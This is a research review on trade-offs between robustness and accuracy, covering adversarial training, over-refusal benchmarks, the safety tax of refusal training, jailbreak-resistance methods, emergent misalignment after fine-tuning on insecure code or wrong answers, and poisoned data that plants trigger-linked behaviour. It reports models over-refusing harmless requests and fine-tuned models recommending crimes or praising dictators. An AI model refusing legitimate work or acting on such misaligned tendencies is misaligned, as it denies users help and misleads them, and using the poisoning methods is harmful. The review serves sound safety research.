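*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. In its example, a classifier predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Many weak features are each a random number with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

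With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature is barely correlated with the label. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A shift of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

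Every classifier faces this choice. One with 99% accuracy on clean inputs is wrong on 1% of examples. The strong feature is wrong in 5%, so even if all the classifier's errors fall there, it gets four-fifths of those examples right, and it must do so by following the weak features against the strong one. An attacker can make any ordinary example look like one of these by reversing the weak features. The classifier will then be right at most a fifth of the time in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is correct, which caps its accuracy under attack at 19%.

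Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, replied that real images are usually different. A change too small to see doesn't alter what a picture shows, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained model still scored 100% on the training pictures, with and without the attack. Its failure to do the same on new pictures suggests that it had too little training data.

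They illustrate this with a function shaped like a staircase, where most of the data lies at the centres of the steps. A straight line through a few of those points predicts the others well. Robust training also requires a flat step around each point, so the model has to learn a staircase, and it can learn little about the steps in between from a few points. With enough data, the robust model eventually does better.

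The gap on CIFAR-10 also shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues added training images, although their conclusion that it would close was an extrapolation. Unlabelled data can help too. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a general form of robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra examples and a second model trains robustly on both these and the original data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) likewise concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

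In practice, adversarially trained image models are still less accurate on clean data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four tests, and only two adversarially trained models beat their counterparts, by 0.4 points each. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the ordinary models' scores were taken from published results, not from controls trained for the comparison, and about half came from a similar design rather than the same one. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the average loss was still 4.0 to 14.0 points.

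### From wrong labels to refusals

For a chat model, the worst case is a disguise that gets a harmful request answered. The objective becomes

min over θ of the average over harmful requests of [ max over disguises of the chance of a harmful answer ]

Developers usually carry out the outer step by training the model to give a fixed refusal to each disguised request.

A chat model can reduce this objective to zero by refusing every request, because the formula doesn't reward answers to harmless ones. The image version has no such trivial solution, since a classifier that labels every picture a cat is wrong about most of them. Developers of chat models have to add a reward for harmless answers separately, and much of the over-refusal in the experiments below depends on how well they did so.

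### How researchers measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask for a definition or mention violence in a video game. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person instead of a Python process. The unsafe questions show whether a model does well on the safe ones by answering everything.

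With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to models reacting to single words instead of the whole question.

XSTest later became too easy for some models, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the rewrites were harmless. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The test also includes 600 harmful prompts to check that models still refuse those.

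Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. The hard subset contains prompts chosen because models refused them. The share of harmful prompts could be higher there, since models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt. Refusal rates on the subset are also higher than they would be in everyday use.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Adding a system prompt that asked for safe and helpful answers increased both kinds of refusal, but the balance between them varied widely by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones.

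### The safety tax

The largest loss of general ability comes from ordinary refusal training, with no adversarial search. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 1,000 harmful requests for five epochs. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal paired every request with short, fixed reasoning and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contained long reasoning written for each request.

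| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy on the three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying Qwen model scored before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points, and the model still answered nearly a third of harmful requests.

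The DirectRefusal examples taught the model to think briefly as well as to refuse, and thinking briefly could by itself ruin its ability to do mathematics. Huang and colleagues call this loss a safety tax, which suggests that the model gives up reasoning in exchange for safety. A control trained on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much of the loss is related to safety.

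Results from two other models also make the trade-off between safety and capability look less direct. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model trained on the same data lost only one point on GPQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a closely related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, so they already resembled the trained model's own writing. Irpan and colleagues' experiments with older models' answers also support this explanation. However, the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the small loss may be partly because the training had little effect on the model overall.

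### Training on mistakes and their corrections

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, perturbed the reasoning instead of the request. They noticed that safety-trained models often began reasoning well, then gradually drifted toward either a harmful answer or excessive caution about a harmless request. Training data that contains only flawless reasoning has no examples of how to recover from this drift.

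The dataset has 1,000 examples. In 800 of them, the request is harmful, and the reasoning contains the start of a justification for helping, followed by a correction and a return to refusal. In the other 200, the request is harmless, and the reasoning contains a suggestion to refuse, followed by a correction that this was a false alarm. A stronger model wrote the errors in advance, so this is not min-max adversarial training, which would search for new errors as the model changed.

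| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before → after | 92.8 → 93.4 | 51.3 → 49.3 | 37.6 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, before → after | 97.0 → 96.2 | 71.4 → 69.5 | 53.0 → 52.4 |

Five of the six scores fell, but none by more than two points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so two points is less than one problem, and the rise on MATH-500 is three problems out of 500. Zhu and colleagues fairly conclude that reasoning ability survived, although a small real loss would produce the same scores.

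Over-refusal barely rose either. The next table compares AdvChain with other safety datasets, again using DeepSeek-R1-7B. WildJailbreak contains both disguised harmful requests and harmless ones.

| Training | Harmful answered: HarmBench (%) | Disguised harmful answered: WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless refused: XSTest (%) | Harmless refused: WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 26.0 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
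| AdvChain | 4.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 12.7 |
| STAR-1 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 42.0 | 33.3 |
| SafeChain | 38.0 | 24.0 | 28.8 | 14.7 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 66.4 | 60.6 |

RealSafe-R1, trained on 15,000 examples, was the safest model but refused two-thirds of XSTest's harmless questions. STAR-1 is the most useful comparison for AdvChain, because Zhu and colleagues took AdvChain's harmful requests from it. AdvChain was safer than STAR-1 and refused less than half as many harmless questions.

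The corrected mistakes may not explain all of the reduction in over-refusal. AdvChain's 200 harmless requests come with helpful answers, and ordinary helpful examples might have prevented much of the over-refusal by themselves. When Zhu and colleagues increased the share of harmless examples, the model made fewer unnecessary refusals but became less resistant to harmful requests. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss evasive answers.

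### Refusing by rote

A model trained on fixed refusals can learn to open its answer with one stock sentence without learning what to do if an answer starts badly. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, found an extreme case in a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained with DAT, an earlier adversarial method. They sampled 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests, and 99.66% were the same text. Before DAT training, the model had produced 99,699 different responses.

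DAT made the model's own stock refusal more likely and other refusals far less likely, including ones that the original model might have written. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly. It usually broke off or wrote nonsense, and sometimes it complied. A test that checks only how answers begin would miss this behavior.

Adversarial self-distillation tries to teach recovery with two copies of the same model. The student receives a disguised harmful request and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the plain request, which it would normally refuse. At every token of the student's answer, training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

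Σ p · ln(p/q)

where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. Suppose the student has already written "Sure," and now gives "here" a probability of 0.8 and "but" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50 = 1.36, and lowering it moves the student towards "but". Output matching, by contrast, gives the model no guidance on how to continue from its own bad start.

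Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that, from any point in an answer, the student's chance of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2), where K is the expected sum of these token differences over the rest of the answer. If K is 0.02 and the teacher would refuse 90% of the time, the student refuses at least 80% of the time. The guarantee is useless once K reaches 2, or if the teacher itself wouldn't eventually refuse. The training loss only approximates K, so the proof is more useful as an explanation of the method than as a guarantee of its results.

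A second part of the loss, the anchor, makes the same comparison on harmless prompts, with both copies given the same text. It keeps the student close to its original behaviour. The first column of results below shows the number of harmful requests, out of 100, on which at least one of five kinds of attack succeeded.

| Model and training | Attack succeeded | MMLU (%) | XSTest questions answered (%) |
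|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 100 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 100 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47 | 63.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 8 | 63.3 | 44.0 |

Self-distillation made both models much harder to attack than DAT did and lowered their MMLU scores by less than a point. But the share of XSTest's harmless questions that Qwen answered fell from 84% to 31%. It refused 92% of the requests for definitions, none of which it had refused before.

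Nearly all of Qwen's refusals were indirect, and some still contained useful information. In one, the model called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it. The drop in the XSTest score overstates how much help users lost, though it is still a fault to call a harmless request inappropriate.

After one round of training, Llama answered 75.6% of the XSTest questions with the anchor and none without it. A comparison model trained on fixed refusals answered 40.4% with the anchor and 1.2% without it.

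In the final Llama run, half of the 1,000 anchor prompts were harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, but the share of XSTest questions the model answered still fell from 80% to 44%. Irpan and colleagues had suggested that including such prompts in the training data would solve over-refusal. However, the anchor only preserves the original model's behaviour, and examples with good written answers might better teach the model to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones.

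### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that safety-trained models often decide whether to refuse before they reason. Their remedy is to let the model explore a harmful reading of a request and then judge it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, by reinforcement learning. On harmful requests the two parts of a response earn opposite rewards:

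reasoning reward = min(harmfulness of the reasoning, 0.3)

answer reward = 1 − harmfulness of the answer

An automatic moderation system scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. On harmful requests, the model's reasoning earns a reward equal to its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and its answer earns 1 minus its harmfulness score. For example, reasoning that scores 0.5 earns 0.3, and an answer that scores 0.02 earns 0.98. The cap removes any incentive to make the reasoning score above 0.3. On harmless requests, the model earns a reward for helpfulness instead.

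Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole response didn't work well. Answers soon became as safe as they could be, and the easiest way to increase the total was then to make the reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made those answers less helpful. SEAR therefore applies one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer.

| Rewards used in training | Combined safety and compliance | Safety after a harmful start: ClearHarm | Safety after a harmful start: Fortress |
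|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both, added together | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Both, kept separate (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

SEAR did best on all three measures, and its combined score beat the 0.909 of an earlier 7-billion-parameter model. For the last two columns, Kim and Kumar replaced the beginning of the model's reasoning with harmful text and scored the final answer. Each row averages the weights of four training runs, so a single lucky run is less likely to explain the results. However, SEAR's gains over simply adding the rewards are small.

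The combined score can hide an imbalance between the share of attacks resisted and the share of harmless requests answered, because it is the square root of the average of their squares. A model that refused everything would score √((1 + 0)/2) = 0.71, slightly more than a model with 0.70 on both. A score of 0.930 leaves less room for imbalance, since neither share can be below 0.85.

By design, SEAR also writes more harmful reasoning than other models. Kim and Kumar mainly care about the final answer, but a developer who shows users the reasoning would have to treat it as a risk too.

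### Over-refusal in released models

Over-refusal can be low overall but still be a problem in one field. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

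Some refusals also now come from separate classifiers rather than the chat model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5.1 to block some harmless cybersecurity work. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Testing Fable 5.1 without its classifiers would understate how often users get refusals. These comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of robustness training, because successive models differ in many other ways.

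### Whether the cost is inherent

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats a loss as part of the definition of the safety tax, saying that safety tuning will "inevitably sacrifice model general performance". It notes that known remedies reduced the loss without removing it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, so the tax is zero if the model keeps its score. This definition is better because it doesn't assume a loss, and the measured losses vary too widely to treat the tax as fixed. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA without becoming safer, whereas AdvChain made two models much safer with losses of two points or less.

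Tsipras and colleagues' proof applies when an attacker can reverse the most accurate cues, so it doesn't settle whether safety training must cause over-refusal either. The wording of a question about killing a Python process is enough to show that it's harmless, and Qwen2.5-14B answered most questions of this kind before its safety training. Refusing harmful requests conflicts with answering harmless ones only when the requests are ambiguous. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods may use the same words as a thief, so a model that sees only those words must answer both or refuse both.

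Narrow data and crude target responses explain the loss of general ability better. Training on fixed refusals reduced that ability far more than training on reasoned ones, and training on responses from a related model reduced it least. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, such as filtering the safety data or freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in safety data gives a better balance. If so, DirectRefusal's fixed wording may have done more harm than its brevity.

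Over-refusal has been harder to remove. Self-distillation replaced the stock refusal with much richer training targets and kept MMLU accuracy almost intact, but its Qwen model refused more harmless questions than the DAT version. Over-refusal also seemed to increase with robustness within a single run. After the first round, Llama still answered most of the XSTest questions it had answered before training, but attacks still worked on almost every harmful request. Circuit breakers, another defence in the same comparison, left Llama answering 79.2% of XSTest, but at least one attack succeeded on 98 of the 100 harmful requests. A low over-refusal rate is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the models being compared resist attacks equally well.

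## Wrong answers in training data and behaviour on unrelated tasks

Most robustness training perturbs the request and keeps the answer correct. Fine-tuning on clean requests paired with wrong answers can lower accuracy on the trained task, and it also produces the largest known changes in behaviour on unrelated tasks. For example, a chat model fine-tuned only on flawed code may start to recommend crimes.

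### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on about 6,000 requests for Python code. The requests were ordinary, but the answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised dictators or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

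The rate of bad answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer because those 48 questions weren't chosen for their answers.

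Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, and neither showed the effect (summarised in *Follow the Gradient*, 2026). One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested, for instance to teach a security course. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, which also depended on whether the user had wanted the flaws.

Later work makes the second control look less reassuring. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gave misaligned answers when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions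 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of the original order.

The effect is also less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code and counted only the difference in misalignment between the two. Only two models became more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. At the last checkpoint before the change appeared, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, so a model can learn most of the narrow task without the wider behaviour.

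### Which bad answers spread

Insecure code is not the most harmful training data of this kind. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them scored worse for alignment. (Some of that test concerned safety and harm, which is close to what the data taught.)

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight fields, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

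A language model had deliberately written those wrong answers. Ordinary human mistakes, which are much closer to the label noise in a real dataset, had a different effect. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on naturally wrong mathematics solutions and on vulnerable code from public projects. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but they also wrote incoherent text, and so did models trained on good human data. Versions that remained coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

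Training on apparently harmless data can also cause some misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 5.9% of coherent responses were misaligned after training on odd but harmless aesthetic preferences. That is close to the rates some open models reach after training on malicious data. Some of the damage attributed to bad answers may therefore come from training on any text unlike the model's usual output.

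### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The most developed explanation is that fine-tuning changes what sort of character the model plays. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, some reckless or malicious. Insecure code is more likely to come from such a writer than from a careful assistant. Making the model act more like that writer therefore lowers the training loss, but it also changes the model's answers to unrelated questions.

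This could happen quickly. Suppose the model starts out 99% careful assistant and 1% malicious writer, and the assistant gives an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time and the malicious writer 90% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious writer by 90. Its probability rises from 1% to 48% after one example and to 99% after two. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds hardly move. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation, but the example shows why the educational request might matter and why an honest mistake, which a careful writer could also make, might have little effect.

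There is good evidence that models contain something like these characters. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal vectors into features and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models.

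Nadaf identified a similar set of directions in the Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. However, this also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the misaligned answers can be separated from that behaviour.

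In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training prompts inside the original model. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. They reject the idea that fine-tuning changes the model's whole character.

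These findings are compatible with a learned character that appears mostly on prompts resembling the training data. They count against a single switch that makes a model bad everywhere. A learned character would explain why insecure code and bad life advice are related, and a prompt's similarity to the training data would help predict whether it brings out bad answers.

### The share of bad data

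Experiments that mix correct and wrong answers support this combined view. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were wrong. On their standard questions, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong. For code, it appeared only at 75%.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested each model on the same questions with and without a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

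| Model | Insecure code in training | Ordinary prompt | Code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Mixing helpful conversations into the insecure code data almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary prompts, even when the conversations made up only a tenth of the data. They reduced it much less on prompts that looked like code. On those prompts, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data barely changed GPT-4o's misalignment rate, and some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code.

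Training on good data afterwards can also leave some misalignment in place. Wang and colleagues nearly removed misalignment on their standard questions by training on about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to code-like prompts after further training on 10,000 helpful examples.

General benchmarks can miss this too. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 20% were harmful recipes for fish dishes and the rest were normal recipes for other food. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and scored as well as the untuned model on TruthfulQA. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

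### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clean data can also help create a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data, which is planted to teach a model something harmful or unwanted. Some poisoned sets had little or no effect on small language models when used alone. When the researchers added clean examples of a similar kind, the models learned the unwanted behaviour, but showed it mainly on prompts with a feature that only the poisoned examples contained. Clean data from unrelated tasks had a much weaker effect or none.

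To take a harmless example, suppose every request in a dataset asks for a film summary and ends with "sent from my phone", and every answer is very short. The short answers could be linked to either the film request or the phone line. If a developer adds film summaries of normal length for requests without that line, only the phone line still predicts a short answer. The model may then give short answers on any subject when a request includes the line. Clarke and colleagues describe a simple statistical model that behaves this way, but offer it only as a possible explanation.

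Their result matters for robustness training because developers often mix clean and perturbed examples of the same task, as Liu and colleagues recommended for code models. Such a mixture has the same kind of contrast between examples with and without a particular feature.

Training on both a misspelt request and its clean version should be harmless if both have the same good answer, because the model then has no difference in answers to associate with the typos. The risk arises when the answers also differ, for example because the misspelt requests came from a forum with ruder replies or because the perturbation made some stored answers wrong. A model could then learn to give worse answers to people who make typos while still doing well on every clean benchmark. This is an inference from Clarke and colleagues' work, which did not test robustness training.

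The result also doesn't show that mixing is usually a bad idea. The experiments covered only a small image classifier and two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers constructed the poisoned data themselves. Aarnes and Setty's fact-checker did slightly worse on unedited claims when its training data included no clean examples. It makes sense to test a model trained on the final mixture, because either part of the data may not reveal the problem on its own.

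### New facts and forgotten ones

Even correct answers can cause errors elsewhere if they contain facts the model doesn't know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using short questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They asked a model each question repeatedly to find the facts it always got right and those it never did. They then trained it on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had always got right before. They count a wrong answer on this test as a hallucination caused by fine-tuning.

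The results below are accuracy in per cent for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the last two rows, training changed only one type of layer.

| Training | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only (control) | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

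The control shows that fine-tuning on questions and answers did not cause the forgetting. In the model that trained on both kinds of fact, held-out accuracy rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers prevented most of the drop, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. This fits *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which found that training small models on facts about new people quickly corrupts the facts stored in their feed-forward layers.

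The forgetting seems to come from interference between similar names. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had names like "Bergadena", made from parts of real place names, and others had random codes. After the model had learned a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. Learning a million places with random codes lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, so the number of new facts can't be the main cause.

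Their explanation treats the model as a memory that stores a vector for each name. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the two names' vectors. Suppose the new fact adds 1.0 to the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, and "Italy" leads by 0.5 for Milan. If the similarity is 0.7, "Greece" gains 0.7 for Milan and overtakes "Italy", but if it is 0.1, the model still answers correctly. In tests with 10,000 invented places of four kinds, the losses grew as predicted when the names were more like real ones, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

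### Self-distillation as a remedy

Self-distillation, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues used to teach refusals, can also protect known facts while a model learns new ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained on known and new facts together with the loss

loss on the correct answer + λ · Σ p · ln(p/q)

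where the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, with p now the teacher's probability and q the student's, and λ was 1. (The method also rescales both sets of probabilities.) The first term still rewards the model for learning the new answers.

Held-out accuracy now fell by only about 2 points from its peak, to 91%, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this is because the interference acts through the model's predictions, which a limit on the weights doesn't directly control.

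Self-distillation also worked on ordinary instruction data. The researchers trained the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with standard training but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation. Self-distillation also gave a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval, 52.3% against 50.5%. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit in much larger models is uncertain.

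Perturbed inputs could cause similar forgetting by accident. If a word replacement changes "France" to "Italy" in "What is the capital of France?" but leaves the answer as "Paris", the model trains on a false fact about a familiar country. Kaplan and colleagues' account suggests that such an example would interfere with real knowledge more than a random string would, but they did not test this.

### Damaged inputs with correct answers

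None of these experiments shows whether damaged requests alone can cause large changes on unrelated tasks. The character explanation gives some reason to doubt that they can. A careful assistant would answer a misspelt request helpfully, so training on such answers should not make a malicious character more likely. This is consistent with Alajrami and colleagues' tests, in which toxicity changed little and mostly fell after training on garbled instructions. But those tests covered a much narrower range of bad behaviour than the insecure-code experiments did. We know of no direct test of emergent misalignment after training on damaged inputs alone, though one may exist.

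A direct test would train four models on versions of the same examples that have clean requests and good answers, damaged requests and good answers, clean requests and bad answers, or damaged requests and bad answers. Comparing the first two models would isolate the effect of damaging the requests, and the third would confirm that the test can detect misalignment. At least one of the base models should be very large, because smaller ones rarely became misaligned after training on insecure code.

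The measurements would need to separate several kinds of change and include a separate test for held-out facts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) track eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, because models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that common tests can count lost capability as misalignment, a particular risk if noisy training makes answers less coherent.

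Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these scores slightly. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a change only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift the same model shows after harmless fine-tuning. Detecting a difference as small as that between 1% and 2% bad answers, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2,300 independent answers per model, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

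The unrelated questions should also come in clean and misspelt versions. Dubiński and colleagues' models looked harmless until the prompts resembled their training data, and a hidden change in a model trained on typos is most likely to show up when the prompts contain typos.

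## Tracking changes in behaviour during training

Most of the experiments so far compared finished models. This can show which side effects a training run had, but not when they appeared, and the developer has to pay for the whole run before finding them. Developers can instead save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from part-way through training, and test each one.

### What a loss curve shows

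Training software already records the training loss, so monitoring it requires no extra measurement. A sudden jump often means that an update was too large or that some of the data is broken. Comparing training loss with held-out loss can also reveal memorisation.

A model can change during training in ways that a smooth loss curve doesn't show. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied two families of models during pretraining and found that their internal representations went through distinct phases while the loss fell almost steadily.

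*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the training loss alone can identify checkpoints that have become broadly misaligned. This method missed 47.0% of the misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the others. This is unsurprising, because the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the stored answers to the training prompts.

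Comparing the loss curves of a perturbed run and its control is even less informative, because the two models predict answers from different prompts. NEFTune's noise, for example, raised the loss on the training examples but slightly lowered it on another dataset. The invented figures below illustrate how misleading the training loss can be.

| Model | Its own training data | Clean held-out text | Misspelt held-out text |
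|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained control | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Trained on misspelt instructions | 1.35 | 1.21 | 1.30 |

The two models are almost equal on the same clean text, and the second model does better on misspelt text, so the misspellings did much less harm than the first column suggests. A fair comparison tests both models on the same text, after the same number of updates and with any training noise switched off. It should also count only the tokens of the response, because a typo can split one word of the instruction into several tokens and so change the average.

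### How one update changes other answers

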